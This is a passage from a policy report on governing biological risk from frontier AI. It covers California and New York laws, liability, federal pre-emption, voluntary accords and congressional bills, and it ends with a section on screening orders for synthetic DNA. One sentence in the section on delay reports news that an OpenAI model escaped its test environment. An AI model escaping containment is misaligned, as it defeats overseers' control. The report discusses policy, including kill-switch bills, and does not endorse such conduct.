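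The new state laws still allow victims to sue developers under existing law. California's SB 53 does not limit existing legal remedies, and its findings refer to developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. New York's law gives victims no right to sue for violations of the law itself, but it also preserves other remedies. California courts can presume negligence when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. A victim there might therefore argue that a large developer that ignored its own framework should have to prove it was careful.

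A victim of a biological attack would find it hard to win such a case. Courts often hold that someone else's deliberate crime breaks the causal link between a company's carelessness and the injury, unless the crime was foreseeable. Developers would have trouble arguing that an attack was unforeseeable, since their system cards discuss biological misuse at length. But the victim would still need to prove that the model's help made a difference, which would be difficult if the attacker had also used papers, videos and other models. New York's law expressly lets a developer argue that somebody else was responsible.

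Negligence suits come after the harm, and the damage from a serious epidemic could exceed everything a developer owns. The threat of a suit probably does more to prevent small and medium disasters than the largest ones. It may also discourage companies from recording their doubts about a model, because those records could be used as evidence against them. Some proposals would protect developers of tested models from such suits.

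Laws against misleading statements can apply before anyone is hurt. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both forbid frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers. A first violation usually brings an order to stop, with fines if the company then disobeys it. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the commission was stepping up an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

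The commission would have a reasonable case against a company that advertised that its model blocked requests for help with weapons while knowing that the filter was off. But it would need to show that the claim mattered to customers, and few people choose a chatbot because of its safeguards against bioterrorism. A company can also avoid such a case by making no promises. Few publications on biological models mention any safeguard, so the commission probably has no statement to enforce for most of those models.

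### The dispute over pre-emption

Congress could pre-empt the American state laws. Federal law overrides conflicting state law under the US Constitution, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The president then issued an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told agencies to consider withholding some federal funds from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act soon afterwards (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*) and the final version in March 2026.

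An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The administration needs either an act of Congress or a court ruling that the state law is invalid. One of its arguments is that such laws interfere with trade between states, but a 2023 Supreme Court decision makes that argument harder to win. The court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs, although most of the affected farmers were in other states, because California treated its own farmers the same way. SB 53 also treats Californian and other companies alike.

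Supporters of pre-emption argue that fifty different laws would be expensive to follow and would slow down American companies, which is a fair concern about AI law in general but a weaker one about these statutes. New York rewrote its law to match California's, and Morrison Foerster describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours will meet both deadlines. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

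Both states can also accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is roughly as strict or stricter. A national law that required frameworks and set a minimum standard for biological risk would probably be better than the state laws, because the federal government could use classified information about threats and draw on its own scientists. If Congress pre-empted the state laws without setting such a standard, the United States would lose its only statutes that require developers to have a threshold for biological weapons.

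So far Congress has done neither, and the voluntary White House accord cannot override state law. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys mentioned in Uuk's newsletter. The new Congress meets in January 2027, the month the RAISE Act takes effect. California is already considering a stronger bill, which would impose "speed limits" on AI development, as CBS News reports in *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

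## Why national legislatures have been slow to bind AI developers

Neither the US Congress nor the British Parliament has passed a law requiring AI developers to test their models for biological dangers. Both governments rely mainly on promises from the companies. Some of those promises are specific and have deadlines, but companies pay no fine for breaking them.

### Promises to governments

The broadest set of promises dates from an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if it could not bring the risks below those thresholds.

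The commitments do not mention biology, so a company could keep its promise without setting a biological threshold, although the leading developers have all addressed the subject. In a separate statement at the same summit, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union cited help with chemical or biological weapons as an example of a severe risk. The commitments also carry no penalty, and no government punished xAI for having only a draft framework by the deadline.

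The first summit, held in Britain in 2023, focused heavily on safety, but later ones put less weight on it. The declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", according to the news site MeriTalk.

Testing agreements let governments examine the models more closely. In November 2023 Britain set up the first government institute for testing advanced AI, and the United States soon followed. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The two bodies are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test models for biological capabilities, and their testers can draw on classified knowledge that a company's staff may lack. But the agreements do not let either institute stop a release, and a company could stop cooperating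 without breaking the law.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a new framework for reviewing frontier models, but the government has kept it confidential, which has made the American arrangements harder to assess. In September, advocacy organisations asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The order limits the review to cybersecurity, so the review may not cover biology.

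The review may also be less voluntary than it looks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. Export controls took Anthropic's models offline in June, so companies have good reason to cooperate. That gives the government influence, but no statute defines what it may ask for or when it must answer.

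The newest promises are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" here means AI. The companies promised to monitor their models for risks, including biosecurity, during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor will then make its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board will oversee the process. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, according to Mascellino.

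The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed in December. By 31 December each must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company also aims to have held a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

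An auditor could be useful in biology. Anthropic's biological classifiers were off for almost a year on its contractors' platforms, and a competent outside auditor might have noticed sooner. However, the accord sets no biological threshold or test, so an auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as intended without assessing whether they are strong enough.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and a company that ignored it would mainly risk his displeasure. Its signatories and supporters disagree about what should follow. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

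### The federal bills of 2026

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The proposals below would do the most to bind frontier developers, but none has passed either chamber.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Department in charge | Stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Government testing of advanced models | Energy | Introduced in 2025; sponsors still seeking a vote |
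| Senate duty of care | Proof of reasonable precautions | Commerce | Talks stalled in September |
| Lieu–Moran bill | A means of shutting a model down | Homeland Security | Introduced in July |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluation by independent bodies | Commerce | New version published |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Commerce | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing and binding safety standards | Commerce | Discussion draft |

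A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department test advanced models and assess the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. The department would be a reasonable choice to assess biological risks, since its national laboratories have long experience with weapons and biodefence. A developer that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

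Hawley told reporters that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "firm it up", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In September the two senators wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote. They argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", as quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). The main obstacle is that the leaders have not scheduled one.

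A second group of senators discussed a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could have asked developers to prove they were meeting it. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

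A duty of this kind would suit biological safeguards fairly well. Because it does not prescribe a particular classifier, engineers could keep improving their methods. An official could also ask for evidence before anyone was hurt, whereas a negligence suit can begin only afterwards. However, "reasonable" would mean little until a regulator or court had decided some cases.

On 10 September, Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators might introduce a bipartisan AI safety bill the following week, but by 29 September the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he wanted to move forward but lacked agreement between the parties, as Everett and Gold report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, was not part of the negotiations.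 She opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak, and wants independent testing.

The House bill on emergency shutdown comes from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies. A company without a switch could have to pay up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed an order could have to pay up to $20 million a day. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes two AI safety groups that support the bill.

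The department's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covered. Officials could use the bill's shutdown power against biological misuse only if the agency counted failures of biological safeguards as emergencies, and not just hacking and loss of control. They could then take a dangerous hosted model offline within hours, but a shutdown order would do little about open weights that people had already downloaded.

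In the Senate, Republican John Kennedy proposed a milder version in which only companies would control the switch. He chose it because he thought a wider AI bill "would be impossible" before the November midterm elections, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects, but fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. Two weeks later, another Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill from Democrat Mark Warner, who promised to keep trying (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026).

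The proposals had become much stronger by December. Democrat Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Democrat Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest because it would place government evaluators inside companies and let them test models before the companies used them, even internally. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities.

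FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of these bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan's original version, written with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have required published safety frameworks and overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Some Democrats and safety advocates disliked the override. The new version leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

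The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This liability applies more clearly to a model that hacks a company by itself than to one that answers a would-be poisoner's question, because the poisoner chose to cause harm. Most of the act would take effect only 18 months after passage, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

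Any bill already introduced will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) suggests that Democratic control could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's outline

Anthropic had also been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill then before Congress. The Next Web reported that Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

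The test of imminence would be especially hard to meet in biology. A model that could help experts design a new pathogen might be very dangerous, but a catastrophe would not be imminent until somebody began using it to do so. Even then, the government might not know who that person was.

In November, Amodei proposed considerably stricter rules in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he opposes a general pause. He would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and allow evaluators to work inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

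Axios reported in December that Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping regulation for its own benefit. The charge deserves to be taken seriously. Large developers can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than new competitors can, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a commercial interest in rules that would reassure investors. The leaked draft also suggests that the company privately wanted less strict legislation than its chief executive later requested in public.

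But most of the duties in the November outline would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals. A compulsory wait between models would hurt the leading companies most, because others could use the time to catch up. In a September post that Solender cites, Trump wrote that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders "into oblivion and bankruptcy". That complaint is hard to reconcile with the claim that regulation would protect them from competition.

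Congress could reduce the risk of capture by exempting small developers, as California did, and by hiring its own evaluators so that the regulator does not depend on companies for expertise. Amodei's stake in the outcome is a reason to check the details of his plan, and legislators can change details like these.

### Testing the explanations for delay

Scientists would probably cite disagreement about the risk as the first reason for the delay. Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026), in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, reviewed the literature and consulted 13 experts. They found only moderate agreement in the field on how close catastrophic misuse is, and they say this leads to different views of how urgently governments should act. The uplift trials described earlier do not settle this dispute.

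However, legislators in California, New York and the EU passed laws on much the same evidence. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would also produce more evidence, so doubt about the risk is a poor reason to reject it. House Speaker Mike Johnson called the danger overstated and Trump called it a "hoax", but they were mainly talking about claims that AI could wipe out humanity. A person can reject those claims and still want chatbots tested for whether they help users with known pathogens.

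Divided authority in Washington is a better explanation. By September, the leading proposals had named three different departments for the main role, and Trahan said she preferred Commerce because it would work in public rather than inside "the national security apparatus". Biosecurity rules also involve the health and agriculture departments, which run the Select Agent Program. Touchberry (2026) found in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that members of the same party also disagree. Lieu has suggested a special House committee on AI to bring the work together.

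This problem has recently shrunk, since the three main December bills all name Commerce. But most bills in the Senate still need 60 of 100 votes. No party will hold 60 seats in January, so even a united Democratic majority would need Republican votes.

Scarce expertise has probably affected the content of the bills more than their progress, because Congress often passes laws before an agency is fully staffed. A regulator would need people who understand both virology and language models, and companies can pay them much more. FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent organisations to test models, and the SAFE AI Act's delay of 18 months would give government time to build up its own staff.

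The speed of AI development has also both discouraged and prompted legislation. Sabra and colleagues argue that work on computers is advancing faster than rules designed for other things, which makes detailed legislation risky. Rapid progress also causes the alarm that leads to new bills. The shutdown bill appeared days after news that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, and the Hawley–Blumenthal letter cited AI agents hacking public systems.

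Legislators have been writing AI bills with computer attacks in mind. The bills often cover biology only by implication, and some of their powers might not apply to it. A sponsor who cared about biosecurity could fix this fairly easily by naming biological misuse among the risks to test for and the emergencies that justify an order.

Competition with China is the reason Republican leaders give most often. Johnson said the United States would lose its "edge to China" under a moratorium, and Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). The argument has some force against proposals to halt or slow development. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026), and the SAFE AI Act could slow progress.

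The race with China is a much weaker argument against a requirement to test for biological dangers. METR estimates that a laboratory trial costs $1.9 million, a small sum for a frontier developer, and China has its own binding rules on risky biotechnology. The administration also undercut the argument in June, when it became worried about Anthropic's models and used export controls that kept them offline for more than two weeks.

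Company lobbying is harder to measure because much of it is private. Industry pressure preceded the weakening of California's law, and companies probably tried at least as hard in Washington. But companies disagree with one another. Leading the Future, a political fund supported by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigns for light national rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that favours stronger safeguards. Lobbying probably explains the details of many bills, such as whether they override state law, better than it explains the absence of any law.

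Presidential opposition is an explanation that closely fits the events of September. Four days after Gold reported momentum in the Senate, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The next day Johnson said that companies could "self-police" and signalled that the House would not act before its six-week recess. The Senate talks had stalled by the end of the month, and Trump presented the accord as his alternative. A president can also veto a bill, which then needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to become law.

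Congress did not pass a frontier AI law in 2023 or 2024 either, even though President Biden was asking for more oversight and had ordered developers to report their tests. Cruz also blamed the standstill on disagreement between the parties. Trump's opposition may be enough to explain why nothing passed in 2026, but a more sympathetic president would still have faced a divided Senate.

No disaster has made delay politically damaging for Congress under either president. Solender notes that the parties now cooperate mostly after crises, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. Biosecurity law partly fits this pattern. Congress first ordered controls on select agents in 1996, but it expanded and strengthened them in 2002, after the anthrax letters. There has been no comparable attack with AI's help, so legislators who want to act early have to persuade colleagues with test scores and forecasts.

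### The case for waiting

Some people think Congress is right to hold back. Rand Paul said legislators needed to understand the subject better before they regulated it, a view Bolt (2026) defends in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator who rejects Trump's talk of a hoax, wants companies to work out their own rules first, and the consequences for breaking them. Congress could then put some of those rules into law.

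A good argument for adopting voluntary rules before statutes is that early statutes can preserve early mistakes. A law passed in 2024 might have treated any model that scored below human experts on a benchmark as safe. Voluntary rules also let companies try several approaches before government chooses one.

Biology also has a famous example of professional self-governance. In 1975, scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to discuss the new technique of combining DNA from different organisms. They had already paused some experiments, and they agreed on precautions for the rest. Sabra and colleagues' list of proposals for better governance includes later efforts of this kind, such as codes of conduct for scientists, as well as approaches that combine professional rules with binding law.

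The Asilomar scientists' rules worked partly because the National Institutes of Health made them conditions of its grants in 1976, and most of the relevant laboratories needed that money. AI developers get their money from investors and customers, who are less likely to withdraw it over a missed safety promise. Wang and colleagues estimated from public disclosures that companies had met only about half of their earlier commitments to the White House.

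Waiting makes more sense for the design of safeguards than for rules that require developers to allow outside tests, report failures and keep records. Those rules would provide the knowledge that Paul wants, and Congress could easily repeal them if the risk proved small.

### Britain's choice to start abroad

Britain lacks several of the obstacles found in Washington. A prime minister with a Commons majority can usually pass a bill without the opposition's help, and the government already has one of the world's best-known AI testing institutes. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It won a large majority, but the government has not introduced such a bill.

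The Guardian reported in February 2025 that British ministers had delayed the country's AI bill because they wanted to stay close to the Trump administration. Britain also wants investment from American AI companies. A smaller country may see little benefit in acting first if it expects developers to respond by releasing their models elsewhere.

In September 2026 a British parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. In a speech on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham instead called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes to use the position to secure a "Manchester Compact". The prime minister's office says the compact would cover human oversight, beneficial use, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated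 these principles should come before a domestic bill.

Independent checks and incident reports could help with biosecurity, but an international statement of principles would bind developers only if governments turned it into law. Agreement may also be difficult. Under American leadership this year, all G20 members endorsed non-binding principles that encourage light regulation and advise against creating new AI regulators.

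The best argument for Burnham's approach is that biological threats cross borders and most leading developers are based abroad, so a shared standard would reach more of them than a British statute could. In the meantime, though, Parliament could usefully pass a short law giving the AI Security Institute the right to test powerful models offered in Britain for biological dangers. The institute can now do this only with the developer's consent.

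## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

In synthesis screening, companies that sell synthetic DNA check each order and the customer before filling it. People who disagree about almost every rule for AI models mostly agree on screening. In June 2026 the chief executives of four AI developers asked Congress to make it compulsory, and in November the White House made it a condition of federal life-sciences funding. No federal statute requires it yet, so a supplier whose customers take no federal money can still skip it.

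### Why agreement comes more easily here

A supplier can stop a dangerous order without knowing where the sequence came from. The check is the same whether the customer found the sequence in a paper, got it from a chatbot or used a biological AI model with open weights. A screening rule therefore applies even to designs from models that no government regulates. It also leaves scientists free to publish papers and software, so it avoids most of the free speech problems that a licence for models would raise.

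*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a strategy from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), describes synthetic DNA as the best available point of control. Almost every route to engineering a pandemic pathogen depends on it, and a few suppliers and countries make most complex genes.

Politicians can present screening as good for American industry. Tom Cotton, the Republican senator behind the main bill, said American biotechnology was too important to let "bad actors" misuse it or "outdated federal policies" hold it back, according to Idaho Business Review's *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026).

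Unusually, much of the industry wants mandatory screening. Many large suppliers already screen orders and must compete with firms that save money by not screening. NTI reports that major US synthesis companies have endorsed a law covering the whole American market. AI developers have no comparable history of paying for a safeguard for over a decade while competitors went without it.

### What happens to an order

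Details vary between suppliers, but according to Epstein and colleagues, the industry's protocol and government guidance set out much the same steps. The supplier starts with a know-your-customer check. It takes the customer's name, institution and contact details and compares the name with government lists of people and organisations it may not supply. The supplier has reason to ask more questions if the order doesn't match the customer's stated work or the method of payment is odd.

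Software then compares the ordered sequence with databases of pathogens and toxins. The detergent maker's enzyme should pass this check. If the software finds a match, a human expert reviews the order and decides whether to accept it, investigate the customer further or reject it.

Researchers who develop vaccines and antidotes need DNA from dangerous organisms, so a match is not evidence of wrongdoing. The supplier's decision often depends on whether the customer has a believable purpose and a suitable laboratory. Under US guidance, a supplier that still has doubts after asking the customer should contact the FBI.

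Finally, the supplier keeps a record. In the United States it usually does so for eight years, because prosecutors have that long to bring a case against someone for possessing a biological agent without a peaceful purpose. If screening fails, investigators may still be able to use the record to trace a sequence to its buyer.

Confidentiality complicates screening, because a company's new sequence may be a valuable secret and a published database of dangerous sequences would help people who want to cause harm. SecureDNA, which began as a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2019, compares encrypted orders with an encrypted database to protect both. Its software is free, as is a separate open-source tool from IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation.

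### The industry's protocol

In 2002 American scientists made poliovirus from purchased DNA, without starting from a live virus. Four years later a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to buy a small fragment of the smallpox virus's genome, which the supplier agreed to deliver to a house in London. The fragment was too short to be dangerous, but the article embarrassed the industry and showed that many suppliers did not always screen orders.

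Suppliers then began to write common rules, partly to ensure that any regulation would be sensible. They soon disagreed about cost. In 2009 two of the largest firms proposed a fully automatic check against a chosen list of worrying sequences, which they would keep updating. This would have been faster and cheaper than having experts review matches, but critics said it would miss more, and the firms withdrew the idea within months. That November five companies, including those two, formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol kept human review.

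The US health department issued screening guidance in 2010. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal review, it was the first such guidance from any national government. It was voluntary, even for scientists with federal grants. A 2015 study by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research organisation, found that most suppliers were following it anyway. The study also noted that federal grantees made up a very large share of customers, so a condition on their grants would give suppliers a strong reason to comply. The government did not write such a condition until 2024.

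*Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* finds that, under voluntary screening, gaps in the guidance and standards led suppliers to assess risks inconsistently.

### The 2024 framework

The Biden administration's 2024 framework was the first to make screening a condition of federal funding. From 26 April 2025, grantees were to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers had to check orders for stretches of 200 nucleotides (letters of DNA or RNA) that matched a sequence of concern. This length was to fall to 50 in October 2026. Suppliers also had to check that customers ordering sequences of concern were legitimate, report suspicious purchases and keep records for at least three years.

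The framework's weakness was that it trusted suppliers to assess themselves. A supplier could choose any screening software but was to apply federal technical standards where they existed (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). A grantee could meet the purchasing rule by finding a statement of compliance on the supplier's website (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Customers*, 2025). The government had planned technical standards and stress tests, but the responsible agencies had not produced them by the time President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025.

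The funding condition had been due to start nine days before Trump, in his May 2025 order on biological research, directed officials to revise or replace the framework. The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, Epstein and colleagues heard from American researchers who were unsure which rules applied to them.

### The national policy of November 2026

The new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6, keeps the funding condition, which also applies to those who receive federal money through another grantee. The policy adds outside verification of suppliers. To qualify as an "Adherent Supplier", a company must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

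NIST has the central job. It will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test both suppliers and screening systems with simulated suspicious orders, according to NTI. Verified screening systems will also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, so the government will not depend only on suppliers to report them.

The policy is stricter about benchtop synthesisers than the 2024 framework, which covered their sale. A legitimate buyer could still misuse the machine later or let someone else do so. Under NSTM-6, a new machine must not run any job unless a verified screening system has authorised it, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

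Officials will introduce the policy in stages over 340 days, and it will take full effect in October 2027. A grantee that violates it can lose funding, be banned for up to five years, and be sued under the False Claims Act. The policy imposes these serious penalties on people who take federal money, while a supplier that screens badly mainly risks losing its certification and the customers who need a certified supplier.

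### The same order from two customers

Suppose that in November 2027 a university laboratory and a start-up both want to develop an antidote to a toxin. Each orders the same 900-nucleotide gene for a harmless part of the toxin. The university scientist has a federal grant, and investors fund the start-up.

The university has to use a certified supplier. The supplier verifies the scientist's identity and runs the sequence through its screening system, which flags the similarity to the toxin and reports it. The supplier asks what the DNA is for, sees evidence of the antidote project, and fills the order. It stores the record until at least 2035. If the scientist had used a cheaper, uncertified supplier, the university could have lost its federal life-sciences funding.

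The start-up can buy from any supplier. If it picks the same one, it will probably go through the same checks, because running a separate procedure for private customers would be inconvenient. But NTI notes that nothing requires suppliers to screen private customers. An uncertified supplier could ship the DNA without any screening, and neither company would have violated the policy.

Other laws would not fill the gap in this example. The Select Agent Program covers some DNA that can produce a working toxin, but this gene encodes only a harmless part of one. Export controls could apply if the supplier sent controlled material abroad, but they would not apply to an ordinary domestic sale to an American.

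Most private customers are harmless, and federal money supports most of the relevant research. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25 per cent of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. That share matters less for security than it seems to, because someone planning an attack would not need to work in a typical laboratory and could look for a supplier that does not screen orders.

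IFP argues that screening can work well without full coverage, but that about 80 per cent of suppliers would have to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. Partial coverage relies on outsiders not knowing which suppliers skip the checks. A funding condition makes that hard to keep secret, because grantees have to be able to find out which suppliers are certified. A rule for all suppliers would not have this problem.

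NSTM-6 seems intended to have wider coverage. It says agencies should apply the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but gives no method for doing so. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of interviews in the journal Science, reports that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, hopes the policy will push suppliers to screen everyone. Many suppliers may well do so, since federal grantees are too important a market to lose.

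### Three bills in Congress

A statute could require screening no matter who pays, and a U.S. Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), would do so. Cotton introduced it in January with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would cover anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, as well as makers and resellers of synthesis machines. A foreign supplier with American customers would have to comply, and the start-up in the example would face the same checks as the university.

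The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would then review them at least every two years. It would maintain the list of sequences of concern, with a fast procedure for adding new ones. Auditors would examine suppliers' work and send them test orders at random intervals. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approved status.

The attorney general could sue a supplier that violated the screening rules or gave false information. A court could order the supplier to stop and award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual or $750,000 against a company. These sums are modest for a large supplier but could ruin a small one, and a court order would matter to both.

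The bill would also let suppliers share information about suspicious orders through a central system that protects customers' secrets. This could reveal patterns that no single supplier would notice, and NSTM-6's direct reports to federal authorities may also help reveal them. S. 3741 does not list record-keeping among suppliers' duties. Commerce might include it in the screening rules, but it would be safer for Congress to put it in the bill, since NSTM-6 already requires certified suppliers to keep records for eight years.

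The House has a related bill, H.R. 10197, to improve the security of DNA and RNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". Congress's power over that commerce lets it regulate businesses that take no federal money. The bill's sponsors introduced it on 31 August, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to combine the bill with S. 3741 and cover suppliers' foreign customers as well as American ones. The merged bill would also let NIST test screening systems against AI-designed sequences.

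H.R. 3029 has advanced the furthest, but it would not regulate anyone. It would have NIST research better screening methods and bring together companies, universities and non-profits to agree on good practice. The House passed it on 20 July under a fast procedure for bills with broad support. In the Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), the bill's Republican manager, Brian Babin, assured members that it "does not create a new regulatory regime". The House Science Committee likewise promotes the bill in a summary as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation".

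The three bills would work well together, because a legal duty to screen does little good if nobody can measure whether the screening works. But H.R. 3029 could not replace the other two, because a supplier that ignores voluntary standards today could also ignore better ones.

H.R. 3029 had reached the Senate by 21 July. S. 3741 went to the Senate Commerce Committee in January, and *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a page from AIP, a physics organisation that tracks science policy, lists no action on it since. Like the AI bills, all three bills will expire in early January, so NTI is already aiming for a law early in the next Congress.

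Hopkins blames the slow progress of this popular idea on a Congress that passes few bills of any kind and on disputes over which committees are in charge. The three screening bills have gone to three different committees. Even when there is agreement, a supporter in the Senate also has to persuade leaders to give floor time to a subject that few voters have heard of.

Some states have started to act without waiting for Congress. A 2022 California law requires the California State University system to write guidance on buying from suppliers with safeguards, and legislators in California and New York have proposed wider screening rules. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article in The Scientist, credits California for acting but warns that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

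### The developers' open letter

Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), organised the letter from AI executives, which appeared late on 3 June 2026. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories. Nobel laureates, national security specialists from both parties, leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, and Wormuth, the president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, also signed.

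The signatories asked Congress to act before the end of its current session. They wanted suppliers and makers of synthesis machines to check sequences, verify customers and keep records of their sales, including orders that look harmless on their own. In the text reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), they called the evidence on AI's present-day risk "genuinely mixed" and said that the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI.

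The letter contains no demands on AI developers, such as tests of models, safeguards on chatbots or limits on open weights. Three weeks later, a senator quoted its warning about AI in a letter to the White House science office (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026).

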